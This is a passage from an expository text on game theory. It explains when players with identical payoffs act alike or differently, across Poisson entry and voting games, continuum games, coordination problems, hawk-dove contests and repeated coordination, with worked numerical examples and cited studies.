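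A label can matter, however, if it contains information about the other players. Suppose there are five players and everyone knows that exactly two are red. If only red players enter, there are always two entrants, as in the ten pure equilibria. A red player expects one rival and earns 1, while a blue player who entered would face two rivals and lose 1. Each player's colour affects their beliefs, so the model must include it. Labels also matter if players can see each other's labels before they act, as when a pair uses them to coordinate.

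### One player or a million

*Random-Player Games* (Milchtaich, 2004) develops a more general theory, in which chance can determine the set of players in almost any way. An example in the introduction shows why such games need their own theory. There is either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability, and the problem is to determine how likely it is, from a player's point of view, that there are others.

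An outsider should assign probability 1/2 to the game having more than one player, but someone who is playing should assign a much higher probability. Suppose the players come from a pool of a million people. If the game has only one player, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being that player. If it has a million players, everyone is in it. For someone who is playing, the odds are therefore a million to one that there are others.

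Milchtaich traces the wrong answer to the standard model of incomplete information, which gives each player beliefs in every possible state of the world. When the number of players is random, the player isn't in the game in some of those states.

In the entry game, this error would make players enter too often. Suppose there is either one player or nine, with equal probability. A player who thought the probability of nine players was 1/2 would expect four others, and the equilibrium probability of entry would seem to be 3/8 again. The correct probability of nine players is 9/10, so a player should expect 7.2 others, and the true equilibrium probability of entry is about 0.21. If everyone entered with probability 3/8, entrants would lose 2.4 on average.

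### Why an endless list of names does not work

A Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so a model with named players would need an infinite list of them. Milchtaich proves that no way of selecting players from such a list can give them all the same beliefs about how many others are playing.

If the game always takes the first names on the list, for instance, player 10 knows that at least nine others are playing, while player 1 might be alone, even though both have the same payoffs.

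For a general proof, suppose the average number of players is 4, and consider the event that there are at least n players. Since every game where this happens includes at least n people, being in the game makes the event at least n/4 times as likely for the average player. If all the players have the same beliefs, this holds for everyone on the list.

But if someone takes part with probability q, learning that they are in the game can make an event at most 1/q times as likely. So 1/q must be at least n/4, which means q is at most 4/n. The number of players has no limit, so this must hold however large n is, and q must be zero. If everyone on the list has zero probability of taking part, nobody ever plays, and the average cannot be 4.

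The problem doesn't arise if the number of players has a maximum. We can then put the maximum number of names in a hat, choose the number of players at random, and draw that many names. If the list of names is infinite, there is no fair way to draw from it.

It also doesn't arise if the names form a continuum, for example if each player's name is a random number between 0 and 1. No particular number then has a positive chance of coming up, but the total number of players can still be Poisson. The theorem therefore allows Poisson games, but it shows that we cannot treat them as ordinary games with a very long list of equally placed players.

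### When each type is one person

Milchtaich interprets a type either as a list of attributes, which several players may share, or as a single potential player, who may or may not take part. The mathematics is the same, but equal treatment is a weaker requirement under the second interpretation because each potential player can have their own strategy. People with identical payoffs can therefore again behave differently.

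For example, players whose names are numbers below 3/8 can enter while all others stay out. This is an equilibrium of the Poisson entry game for the same reason that entry by red players is, and it leads to the same distribution of entrants.

Letting strategies depend on players' names has more effect when the pool of potential players is small. Suppose eight people each take part with probability 1/2, so there are again four players on average. In one equilibrium, three particular people enter whenever they take part, and the other five never enter. At most three people can then enter, and the probability that nobody does is 12.5%. In the equilibrium where all eight use the same strategy, each person who takes part enters with probability 3/7. All eight might then enter, and the probability that nobody does is 14.5%.

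If 800 people each take part with probability 0.005, and 300 of them always enter when they take part while the other 500 never do, the chance of no entrants is 22.2%. It is 22.3% if all 800 instead enter with probability 3/8 when they take part, and also 22.3% in the Poisson game with the same average number of entrants. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) obtains Poisson games as a limit of this kind for route choice in traffic, where each driver has a small chance of being on the road. As the pool grows, the effect of any one person's identity on the overall result shrinks towards zero.

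### Voting when everyone knows the electorate

These models suit elections because a vote is worth casting only if it might change the result, which depends on how many others vote. In 1983, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed elections in which voting is costly and everyone knows how many supporters each side has. They looked for equilibria in which all supporters of the same side vote with the same probability.

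Suppose three people support A and two support B. Each gains 1 if their side wins, a coin toss settles ties, and voting costs 5/16. A vote raises a side's chance of winning by 1/2 if the side would tie or lose by one vote without it, and has no effect in other cases. A person is therefore indifferent between voting and abstaining when the probability of one of those two results is 5/8.

If A's supporters vote with probability q and B's with probability 1 − q, this probability is the same for all five:

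q(1 − q)²(4 + 2q).

It equals 5/8 at q = 1/2 and at about q = 0.24, so there are at least two equilibria in which supporters of the same side use the same strategy. There are also equilibria in which two of A's three supporters always vote and the third never does.

| A's three supporters | B's two supporters | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes with probability 0.24 | Each votes with probability 0.76 | 22% |
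| Each votes with probability 1/2 | Each votes with probability 1/2 | 66% |
| Two vote and one abstains | Each votes with probability 5/8 | 80% |

The split helps A because two votes are certain. But A's supporters need to know which of them will stay at home, and each would prefer to be the one who avoids the cost of voting.

Exact knowledge of the electorate can also lead to implausible predictions. If each side has 500 supporters and the cost of voting is at most 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which all 1,000 people vote. The result is a tie, so anyone who stayed at home would make their side lose. With one more supporter on either side, full turnout is no longer an equilibrium, because everyone on the smaller side would bear the cost of voting and still lose.

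If the number of supporters on each side is instead Poisson with mean 500, the chance of such a close result is much lower, so everyone votes only if the cost is at most about 0.013. In the 1994 working paper version of *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*, Myerson reviews how assuming a known set of players can make the analysis of costly voting more complicated and less realistic.

### Voting when nobody knows the electorate

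Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025), in *No Midcost Democracy*, use a Poisson model to study how costly voting should be. A majority prefers A to B. Some citizens, called partisans, always vote, and the others vote only if it is worth the cost. Non-partisans who support the same side have the same type.

In a "coin-toss equilibrium", non-partisans on both sides randomise, and the two sides receive the same number of votes on average, even though A has more supporters. To see why, let a and b be the average numbers of votes for A and B. The chance of a tie is the same for everyone, but with Poisson numbers, A is one vote behind b/a times as often as B is. If people on both sides are indifferent at the same cost of voting, each side must be equally likely to be one vote behind, so a = b, and B's supporters must vote more often than A's because there are fewer of them.

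For example, suppose there are 1,000 citizens on average, 60% of them prefer A, 10% on each side are partisans, and voting costs 0.02. There are then three type-symmetric equilibria:

| A's non-partisans who vote | B's non-partisans who vote | Average votes for A and B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 44% | 199 and 199 | 50% |
| None | 2% | 60 and 48 | 88% |
| None | None | 60 and 40 | 98% |

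The coin-toss equilibrium exists only if the cost is between about 0.014 and 0.036. At lower or higher costs, A gets more votes on average in every equilibrium. Gersbach and colleagues therefore recommend setting the cost either very low or fairly high. This is a precaution, since costs in between may not lead to a coin toss. At a cost of 0.02, A is ahead in two of the three equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one voters will follow.

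The chances of winning in the table assume that the size of the electorate is random. In the paper, the actual numbers are fixed, and citizens only believe that they follow a Poisson distribution. With these fixed numbers, A is certain to win by 60 votes to 40 if only partisans vote, although B's partisans think they have a chance.

Gersbach and colleagues also show that the same equilibria can arise without randomisation if supporters of the same side may act differently. In the coin-toss equilibrium, about 139 of A's 540 non-partisans and about 159 of B's 360 would always vote, and the rest would never vote. The same equilibria arise if two parties each decide how many of their supporters will vote. Citizens don't know who the regular voters are, so only the average turnout on each side affects their decisions. This is why a split among A's supporters makes almost no difference here, whereas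 it raised A's chance of winning from 66% to 80% in the election with five known voters.

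## A beach with a continuum of visitors

In the entry game, one person's identity mattered less as the pool of potential players grew. Some models assume a continuum of players, so that no single person affects the totals. Suppose each visitor to a resort can stay at the hotel, for a payoff of 0, or go to the beach, for a payoff of 1/2 minus the share of all visitors who go there. Chen, Wu and Xu (2024), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, ask whether the equilibrium of an idealised game like this one is useful to players in a real one.

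A continuum of visitors has one visitor for every number between 0 and 1, and the size of a group is the total length of the intervals its numbers fill. For example, the visitors between 0.2 and 0.5 make up 30% of the total, and a single visitor makes up 0%.

### Half of them have to go

Visitors prefer the beach to the hotel if less than half of them go to the beach, and prefer the hotel if more than half do. In any pure equilibrium, exactly half must therefore go to the beach, so identical visitors act differently.

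The visitors still all get the same payoff, 0. Players of the same type always do equally well in an equilibrium of a continuum game like this one, because a player doing worse could copy one doing better without changing the totals. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who swerves cannot get the other's payoff by going straight, because both would then crash.

With a finite number of visitors, this is one of the crowding games from the section on eight players, and payoffs still differ slightly. If there are 99 visitors, 49 go to the beach in a pure equilibrium and get about 0.005 each. A fiftieth visitor would lose the same amount by going. For any odd number n of visitors, the beachgoers' advantage is 1/(2n).

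The rules do not determine which half should go, and a large crowd can't easily agree on it. But the visitors can all toss a fair coin. Half of them then go to the beach, both options pay 0, and everyone uses the same strategy. (Ordinary probability theory does not guarantee that exactly half of a continuum of independent coins land heads. Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining the share of players who take an action as the average of the players' probabilities.)

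### The same coin with n visitors

In a real resort, a visitor who goes to the beach takes up some of the space there. Each of the other n − 1 visitors is on the beach with probability 1/2, so the expected share, including the visitor, is

(1 + (n − 1)/2)/n = 1/2 + 1/(2n).

The average payoff from going to the beach is therefore −1/(2n), and the average payoff from tossing the coin is half of that, −1/(4n). The best deviation is to stay at the hotel, which gives a payoff of 0, a gain of 1/(4n) over the coin toss. The coin toss is thus an approximate equilibrium with an error of 1/(4n), or 0.0025 for 100 visitors.

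In the exact symmetric equilibrium, each visitor goes to the beach with probability (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 44.4% for ten visitors and 49.5% for a hundred. Visitors need to know n to calculate this probability, but they can toss a fair coin without knowing it.

These are averages taken before the coins land. Afterwards, the share of visitors on the beach typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), much more than 1/(4n). For example, if 55 out of 100 visitors go to the beach, each of the 55 would have done better by 0.05 at the hotel. The next table shows how quickly such regrets become rare as n grows.

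| Visitors | Most that anyone can gain by not tossing the coin | Chance that, after the tosses, nobody could gain more than 0.02 by switching |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.0025 | 45% |
| **1,000** | 0.00025 | 82% |
| **10,000** | 0.000025 | 99.99% |

Chen and colleagues give a similar example with two roads. The travel time on the wide road equals the share of drivers who use it, and on the narrow road it is twice that share. With a continuum of drivers, a third take the narrow road and every trip takes 2/3. If n drivers each take the narrow road with probability 1/3, the most any one of them can save is 1/(3n), by always taking the wide road. Chen and colleagues compare this to drivers who choose at random among the routes that a traffic app recommends. The comparison depends on drivers choosing at random and in the right proportions, since the app would cause a traffic jam if they all took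 the first route on the list.

### Two descriptions of a large game

*On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2017) compares the two standard ways to describe a game with a continuum of players.

The first formulation labels each player with a number between 0 and 1 and gives each player a characteristic, which is a payoff function when everyone has the same feasible actions. A pure strategy profile assigns each player an action. It is an equilibrium if almost every player's action is a best reply to the overall distribution of actions, where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total length of zero. If payoffs depend only on a player's own action and this distribution, two players with the same characteristic are of the same type, because swapping their actions leaves the distribution unchanged.

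The second description has no names. The game is simply a distribution of characteristics, such as "30% of the players have payoff function u". An outcome is a joint distribution of characteristics and actions, which gives the share of the population that has payoff function u and takes action a. It is an equilibrium distribution if it meets two conditions:

- The shares of the characteristics match those in the game.
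- All the weight is on pairs (u, a) in which a is a best reply for a player with payoff function u, given the overall distribution of actions.

All visitors in the beach game have the same characteristic. The game's only equilibrium distribution puts half its weight on that characteristic paired with the beach and half on it paired with the hotel.

An equilibrium distribution is symmetric if some rule assigns one action to each characteristic and all the weight is on characteristic-action pairs that follow the rule. Players with the same payoffs then take the same action without randomising. The beach game has no symmetric equilibrium distribution because all visitors share one characteristic, and both actions are taken in equilibrium.

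Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the second description in 1984, in *On a Theorem of Schmeidler*. David Schmeidler had proved in 1973 that a continuum game with finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium. Mas-Colell found the list of players "a sort of straightjacket", in a passage that Khan, Rath and colleagues quote in *Large Distributional Games with Traits*. Without the list, he could prove quite easily that an equilibrium distribution exists whenever payoffs are continuous and the set of actions is compact.

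### When no two visitors are quite alike

Mas-Colell also proved that a symmetric equilibrium distribution exists if there are finitely many actions and no single characteristic has a positive share of the population.

Suppose visitors differ slightly in how much they like the beach. Going pays a visitor 1/2 + t minus the share of visitors who go, where t is uniformly distributed across visitors between −0.01 and 0.01. In equilibrium, visitors go if their t is positive and stay away if it is negative. Half of them are then on the beach, so going pays each visitor t, which is a gain only for those who go.

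Nobody needs to flip a coin in this version, because differences in taste now divide the people whom the rules did not distinguish. These differences can be as small as we like. Harsanyi used the same idea for firms with slightly different costs, although here the differences need not be secret.

Players' payoff functions can differ even when their preferences don't. Khan and colleagues (2017) give an example that amounts to the beach game with 1/2 added to every payoff and the result multiplied by the player's number. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that player's preferences, so they remain identical across visitors. But no two visitors have the same payoff function, so Mas-Colell's theorem applies. Visitors with numbers below 1/2 can stay at the hotel while the rest go to the beach, or the other way round.

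These visitors are all of different types under the exchange test, because when two of them swap actions, they do not exactly swap payoffs. But this equilibrium does not help settle whether people with the same interests must act alike. The visitors' numbers play much the same role as the colours in the Poisson entry game.

Mas-Colell's condition is also stricter than necessary. Suppose 40% of the visitors share one payoff function and each of the others has a different multiple of it. The 40% can all stay at the hotel while five-sixths of the others go to the beach, so that half of all visitors are at the beach. If the group is instead 60% of the visitors, its members cannot all do the same thing. If they all went, the beach would be too crowded, and if they all stayed, the beach would be at most 40% full and they would want to go. In this game, a type has to split only if it makes up more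 than half of the population.

The condition can't be dropped, however. *The nonexistence of symmetric equilibria in anonymous games with compact action spaces* (Rath, Sun and Yamashige, 1995) gives three examples of what goes wrong when the assumptions fail. The first game has finitely many actions and some characteristics with positive shares, and it has no symmetric equilibrium distribution.

### Matching people to actions

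In 1995, M. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun extended Mas-Colell's theorem from finitely many actions to countably many, such as choosing among beaches numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They also showed that any equilibrium distribution can be made symmetric without changing the share of players who take each action.

The proof is similar to matching applicants with jobs. By Hall's marriage theorem, an employer can fill every job with a qualified applicant if, for every group of jobs, the number of applicants qualified for at least one of them is at least the number of jobs in the group. Khan and Sun used a version of the theorem for continuous populations, by Béla Bollobás and Nicholas Varopoulos.

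Given any equilibrium distribution, we can treat the share of players who take each action as the number of jobs to fill. A characteristic is qualified for an action if that action is a best reply to these shares for players with that characteristic. Hall's condition then holds because, for any group of actions, the players who take one of them in the original equilibrium are qualified for it, which guarantees enough qualified players to fill those jobs.

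By the theorem, we can divide the characteristics into separate groups, one for each action, so that each action is a best reply for everyone in its group and each group's size equals the original share of visitors taking that action. Everyone in a group then takes its action. Since the overall shares haven't changed, the best replies haven't either, so this is still an equilibrium. It is symmetric because visitors with the same characteristic take the same action.

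The sizes can be exact only if no characteristic has a positive share. If 10% of the population shares a characteristic, all of those people have to go into the same group, and they may not fit.

### When every number is an action

This method fails if the actions form a continuum. In the second example by Rath and colleagues, no characteristic has a positive share, but one of the equilibrium distributions cannot be made symmetric. In their third example, players choose numbers from −1 to 1 and no symmetric equilibrium distribution exists. Rath and colleagues also show how to build a game of this kind for any uncountable compact metric space of actions.

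Khan, Rath and Sun published a related example in 1997 with the same set of actions. There is one player for each number i from 0 to 1. Player i's best choice is always either i or −i, depending on what the others choose. B(i) is the average of everyone's choices, counting any number above i as i and any number below −i as −i. If B(i) is positive, player i prefers −i. If it is negative, player i prefers i, and if it is zero, both are equally good.

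So each player wants to offset the others, and the argument that they cannot all succeed has three steps.

B(0) is zero because player 0 counts every number as 0. When i rises slightly, the cap rises too, and only the choices of players above i count for more. The slope of B at i is therefore the share of players above i who choose positive numbers, minus the share who choose negative ones. At i = 1, the slope is zero because no players are above i.

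Next, suppose B is positive somewhere. The players there choose negative numbers. As i moves past them, they drop out of the negative group, so the slope increases. So once B rises above zero, it keeps rising more and more steeply, and its slope at 1 is positive. But we know this slope is zero. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out negative values, so B is zero everywhere.

Finally, if B is zero everywhere, then its slope is too, so positive and negative choices must balance above every i. Exactly half of the players in every interval must then choose positive numbers. This is impossible because, by Lebesgue's density theorem, any set of numbers with positive length fills almost all of some short interval.

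The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. It has an equilibrium distribution that splits each characteristic equally between i and −i, but the distribution is not symmetric.

The problem would disappear if players could choose only multiples of 0.01. All the players close to 0.30 would then choose either 0.30 or −0.30. The lower half of this group could choose one and the upper half the other, so that their choices cancelled out. When players can choose any number, no two of them have the same pair of best choices, so no group can split between the same two choices in this way.

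### Two players for every characteristic

Another solution is to add more players of each type. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) considers a simpler game in which i and −i are always player i's best choices, whatever anyone else does. Every combination of these choices is an equilibrium, but none spreads the players' actions evenly from −1 to 1, for the reason just given. The paper then assigns each characteristic to two players instead of one, while keeping the distribution of characteristics the same. One player in each pair can then choose i and the other −i, which spreads the actions evenly.

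The same change gives the 1997 game a pure equilibrium. If the two members of each pair, who are of the same type, act differently, the positive and negative numbers cancel for everyone. No pure equilibrium has both members of every pair acting alike, because their choices would then also be an equilibrium of the game with one player per characteristic, which has no pure equilibrium. As in the beach game, pure equilibria therefore exist, but all of them are asymmetric.

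Doubling the list is enough for these two games, but He and colleagues show that a guarantee for all such games requires a condition they call nowhere equivalence. Every group of players with a positive share must be divisible more finely than the players' characteristics alone would allow. The original list fails this condition because each player's characteristic identifies the player. The doubled list also fails, because no two players in its first half share a characteristic. A set of players with a continuum of people for each characteristic satisfies the condition.

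A stronger condition, saturation, requires the set of players to have an extremely rich collection of subsets. Khan, Rath and colleagues use it in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* for games in which players care about who takes each action as well as how many do. In one of their examples, each player chooses heads or tails to balance the choices of younger players, so if more of them choose heads, the player chooses tails. Although there are only two actions, the game has no pure equilibrium when the players are the numbers from 0 to 1, because exactly half of every age group would again have to choose heads. With a saturated set of players, a pure equilibrium always exists.

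Khan and colleagues (2017) consider games in which no characteristic is shared by a positive fraction of players. They show that an equilibrium distribution is symmetric exactly when every list of players numbered from 0 to 1 whose characteristics are distributed as in the game has a pure equilibrium that produces it. For an asymmetric distribution, every list has such an equilibrium only if the set of players is saturated. This richer set restores existence because players with the same characteristic can choose different actions.

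### One random strategy for each type

We can also keep the ordinary interval of players and let them randomise. In *The individualistic foundation of equilibrium distribution*, Sun, Sun and Yu (2020) define a type-symmetric randomized equilibrium as one in which players with the same characteristic use the same mixed strategy. They prove that when the players are the numbers from 0 to 1, each equilibrium distribution corresponds to exactly one such equilibrium.

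To go from a distribution to the strategies, take the players with a given characteristic and look at how their actions are divided. If 70% of them take action a and 30% take b, each of them takes a with probability 0.7. To go back, combine these probabilities with the shares of the characteristics. (When no characteristic has a positive share, mathematicians define the division with conditional probabilities, which leaves the strategies of a negligible set of players undetermined.)

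In the beach game, the equal split corresponds to the fair coin. The version in which payoffs are multiplied by the visitor's number has many more equilibrium distributions. For instance, visitors numbered below 1/2 can go to the hotel with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3, which puts half of all visitors there. No pure strategy profile produces this distribution, because the hotel guests would have to make up exactly 70% of every interval below 1/2.

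In the 1997 game with numbers from −1 to 1, each player chooses i or −i with probability 1/2. The average is then zero for everyone, and any players who share a characteristic use the same strategy. Mixed strategies therefore allow a symmetric equilibrium with a continuum of players, as they did in finite games, although with a continuum of players and only finitely many actions, a pure equilibrium also exists.

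### Splitting a type into near-copies

Another way to make an equilibrium symmetric is to alter the game slightly. Carmona (2003) proves in *Symmetric Approximate Equilibrium Distributions with Finite Support* that a distribution is an equilibrium distribution exactly when it is the limit of symmetric approximate equilibrium distributions, each from a game with finitely many characteristics. In these approximate equilibria, all but a small share of players get within a small amount of their best payoff, and both the share and the amount shrink to zero as the distributions approach the limit.

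The main trick is to separate people who act differently by giving them slightly different payoffs. In the beach game, adding 0.001 to the value of the beach for half of the visitors creates two types. If the first type goes to the beach and the second stays at the hotel, visitors of the same type act the same way, and half of all visitors are on the beach.

That equilibrium is exact, but in an approximate equilibrium either half of the visitors can go to the beach. If those with the extra 0.001 all stay at the hotel and the others all go, nobody can gain more than 0.001 by switching. As the difference shrinks to zero, both versions approach the asymmetric equilibrium of the original game.

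Carmona presents the theorem as a way to understand asymmetric equilibria through simpler, symmetric games. This approach works because symmetry places no restriction on people who differ even slightly. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that an asymmetric equilibrium treats people fairly.

### From the continuum to a real crowd

A continuum game is a useful model of a large crowd only if its equilibria resemble those of large finite games. *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2020) shows this resemblance in one direction. If a sequence of finite games approaches a continuum game, and their equilibria approach a limit, then that limit comes from an equilibrium of the continuum game, provided players may randomise.

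Without randomisation this can fail. In a finite version of their game, He and colleagues number the players from 1 to 2k, and player j's best choices are j/(2k) and −j/(2k). If even-numbered players choose the positive number and odd-numbered players the negative one, the actions are spread more evenly from −1 to 1 as k grows. In the limit, players can no longer be divided into even- and odd-numbered, and no pure profile gives an even spread.

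The coin toss on the beach goes in the other direction, from the continuum to a finite game. Chen and colleagues study this step for games with many types. They start with a type-symmetric equilibrium of the continuum game, which assigns a mixed strategy to each characteristic. Each player in the finite game then uses the strategy assigned to their own characteristic, and they call the result a direct strategy profile. Players of the same type use the same strategy, and nobody has to know what the others have been told to do.

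Their main theorem concerns a sequence of finite games whose distributions of characteristics approach that of the continuum game. If the rule is continuous, except possibly at characteristics with a total share of zero, the direct strategy profiles are approximate equilibria whose errors shrink to zero. By a second theorem, under the same condition, the actions players end up taking also form an approximate equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, as in the table for the beach.

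Any rule is continuous if there are only finitely many characteristics, because no characteristic has others arbitrarily close to it. The theorem therefore covers drivers of cars, buses and lorries whose travel times depend only on the kind of vehicle. The continuity condition matters when characteristics vary continuously.

Chen and colleagues show why with an example based on rational numbers, those that can be written as fractions. Each player is labeled by a number i between 0 and 1 and chooses 0 or 1. The payoff is i plus the square of the difference between the player's choice and the share of players who choose 1. Players therefore prefer the minority choice and are indifferent when the share is 1/2.

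Suppose players whose number i is rational always choose 1, while every other player chooses 1 with probability 1 − i. The rational numbers have total length zero, so those players don't affect the share choosing 1, which is the average of 1 − i, or 1/2. Everyone is therefore indifferent, so this is an equilibrium of the continuum game.

In a finite game with players 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, every player's number is rational, so everyone chooses 1. Any one player could gain (1 − 1/n)² by being the only one to choose 0. With 100 players, this gain is about 0.98. As n grows, it approaches 1 instead of 0, because the finite games contain only players who could be ignored in the continuum game.

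The rule causes this problem, and it is easy to repair. If every player chooses 1 with probability 1 − i, including those with rational numbers, the equilibrium distribution of the continuum game stays the same. The rule is now continuous, so it also works in the finite games. With 100 players, an average of 49.5% choose 1.

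## Pairs who do best by acting differently

Visitors to a beach can all toss a coin and lose almost nothing, because the crowd is large, but two players who use the same strategy can lose half of their possible payoff. Suppose each chooses A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both toss a coin, each receives 1/2 on average, whereas each receives 1 if one always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

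The game has two asymmetric equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A), and both give each player a payoff of 1. If each player independently chooses A with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. This maximum occurs at p = 1/2, the only symmetric equilibrium.

Both players would be happy with either asymmetric equilibrium, but they have not agreed on one. If each picks one of the two at random and plays their own part in it, they act differently half the time, the same as if each had chosen an action by tossing a coin.

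### Advice that does not depend on names

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten set out to choose a single equilibrium for every game. Their rule against relying on how players are numbered, mentioned earlier in connection with the two firms, also applies to the names of actions. If two games differ only in the names of players and actions, renaming them must turn the solution of one game into the solution of the other.

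Suppose a theory recommends (A, B), so that player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. If we renumber the players, the payoff table stays the same, so the theory must recommend (A, B) again. But the person who was player 1 is now player 2, so the advice to that person has changed from A to B. The requirement therefore rules out (A, B), and (B, A) for the same reason.

In any game, a profile passes this test only if interchangeable players use the same strategy. Here we can also swap the names A and B for both players without changing the payoffs, so the only profile that passes is the one in which each player chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin.

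The requirement makes sense for advice to strangers, because two people who have both read that player 1 should choose A don't know which of them is player 1.

It can also make a lower payoff the better target, as with red in the colour game from the section on four firms. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers have applied this argument to AI agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained only with copies of itself may rely on a convention, such as always naming blue, that a new partner doesn't share.

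### What the players can tell apart

Real players usually know more than the rules of the game. Two drivers both know which side of the road is the left, and two colleagues may know which of them is older. A theory that leaves out all names also leaves out this knowledge, so its advice suits only people who share no such knowledge.

Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, base a method on this objection. They imagine that each player consults a different game theorist, who writes down the game and gives advice. A consultant's own labels, such as "player 1", are arbitrary, but the consultant may use any feature that everyone can recognise, such as the colour of an object. The paper calls a set of such features a frame. The advice must be a Nash equilibrium, and it must treat two actions, or two players, equally if neither the payoffs nor the frame distinguishes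 them.

The next table shows the best average payoff the players can get with such advice, in our game and in a game where they receive 1 if they match.

| What everyone can recognise | Players who want to match | Players who want to differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the payoffs** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Names for the players** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Names for the actions** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Names for both** | 1 | 1 |

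Names for the actions are enough for players who want to match, because both can choose A. They don't help players who want to differ, since two people who reason about A and B in the same way will reach the same answer. (Without common names for the actions, the two games are really one game, because nobody can say whether two choices match.)

A more detailed frame allows more equilibria and never excludes any. When both the players and the actions have names, (A, B), (B, A) and the coin toss all satisfy the conditions. To choose among them, the players need a further principle, which Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm. A preference for equilibria that are better for everyone rules out the coin toss but leaves both (A, B) and (B, A).

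Sometimes the labels on the actions tell players how to act differently. In *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, the two actions are "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", so the Alice and Bob of the section on entry and voting can each tell the truth. They would also act differently if both lied, but neither has reason to expect the other to lie. Players can therefore use an asymmetric equilibrium without talking first, provided each expects the other to notice the same difference and use it in the same way.

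Even a small conflict of interest can undermine such expectations. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. If we rename the actions "my favourite" and "your favourite", they coordinate only when their choices differ, as in our game.

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in 2008 with options labelled X and Y. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76% of subjects chose X, so two subjects chosen at random would match 64% of the time. They then changed the payoffs so that a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with the option determining who got more. 78% of the players in one position and 72% of those in the other chose the option that favoured their partner, and the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that coin tosses would give. When the payoffs were $5 and $10, most subjects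 chose the option that favoured themselves, and the rate was 47%.

Unequal payoffs let each player describe the options as "mine" and "yours", which competes with describing them by the labels X and Y. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics find that their approach fits most of the results, with one exception.

### Owners and intruders

Animals that compete for territory can often tell which of them was there first. Biologists study such contests with the hawk-dove game. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. If both animals fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so the average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. If neither fights, they share the prize.

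| Payoff to the animal on the left | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fights** | −1 | 2 |
| **Yields** | 0 | 1 |

In the symmetric equilibrium without roles, each fights with probability 1/2 and gets 0.5 on average.

Now suppose one animal owns the territory and the other is an intruder, and each is equally likely to be in either role. If all animals follow the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder", owners get 2 and intruders get 0, for an average of 1. An intruder who fought would get −1 instead of 0, and an owner who yielded would get 1 instead of 2, so the rule is an equilibrium.

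All the animals use the same strategy, but the two in any contest act differently because one is the owner and the other is the intruder. The strategy is symmetric over the whole game, in which an animal may be in either role, and asymmetric once the roles are known. The opposite strategy, "yield if owner, fight if intruder", is also an equilibrium with the same average payoff, so the roles make unequal behaviour possible without determining who gives way.

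Roles also make the mixed strategy unstable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group that adopts any other strategy does worse than the rest of the population. Selten proved in 1980 that when the two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must prescribe a single action in each role.

Suppose owners fight half the time, and a few mutants always fight when they are owners but otherwise behave like everyone else. Owners mix only if fighting and yielding have the same expected payoff, so the mutants do as well as other owners. They also do no worse against one another, because owners only meet intruders and mutant intruders behave normally, so nothing stops the mutants from spreading. Without roles, mutants who fight more often would sometimes meet and injure each other, which keeps the mixed strategy stable.

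In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011), Oprea, Henwood and Friedman tested this difference on students in eight sessions, seven with 12 subjects and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, and subjects could switch between fighting and yielding at any time. The prize was worth 12, an injury cost 18, and everyone received an extra 3. In half the periods, each subject played against all the others. In the other half, the software divided the subjects into two groups, and each subject played only against the other group. The instructions mentioned both versions, but nobody was told which one was in use.

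| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted behaviour** | Two-thirds fight | Everyone in one group fights, nobody in the other does |
| **Final gap in fighting between the two halves** | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| **Final earnings, as a share of the maximum** | 55% | 77% |

In the single group, the share who fought reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two groups, one became more aggressive and the other gave way, even though the predicted payoff was 15 for a member of the first and 3 for a member of the second. Once one group fights more than two-thirds of the time and the other less, the first gains by fighting more, since its opponents back down often enough, and the second gains by fighting less, since its opponents usually fight.

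The separation was incomplete after two minutes, with one or two subjects in each group still acting against the pattern. The single-group result is also weaker evidence of random choice than it seems. Oprea and colleagues found that many subjects specialised in one action instead of mixing. When 12 players all face one another, another equilibrium has eight who always fight and four who always yield, so the observed share fits both the symmetric equilibrium and an asymmetric one.

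### Letting chance assign the roles

Players who meet repeatedly can create roles for themselves. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Haller and Crawford analyse repeated games between players with identical preferences, who can base their choices on earlier rounds. In our game, both players can choose at random until their actions differ, and then each can keep repeating that action.

The players have a 1/2 chance of choosing different actions in each round until they succeed, which takes two rounds on average. However long they play, they expect to lose less than one round's payoff. Over ten rounds, each receives about 9 on average, compared with 5 if they keep tossing coins. Both use the same strategy throughout, but their first success distinguishes them, since one is now "the player who chose A".

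In our game, no shared strategy can guarantee success by a fixed round, because two players whose coins keep landing the same way remain indistinguishable. With fair coins, about one pair in a thousand will still be matching after ten rounds. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) therefore evaluates such methods by the worst case as well as the average.

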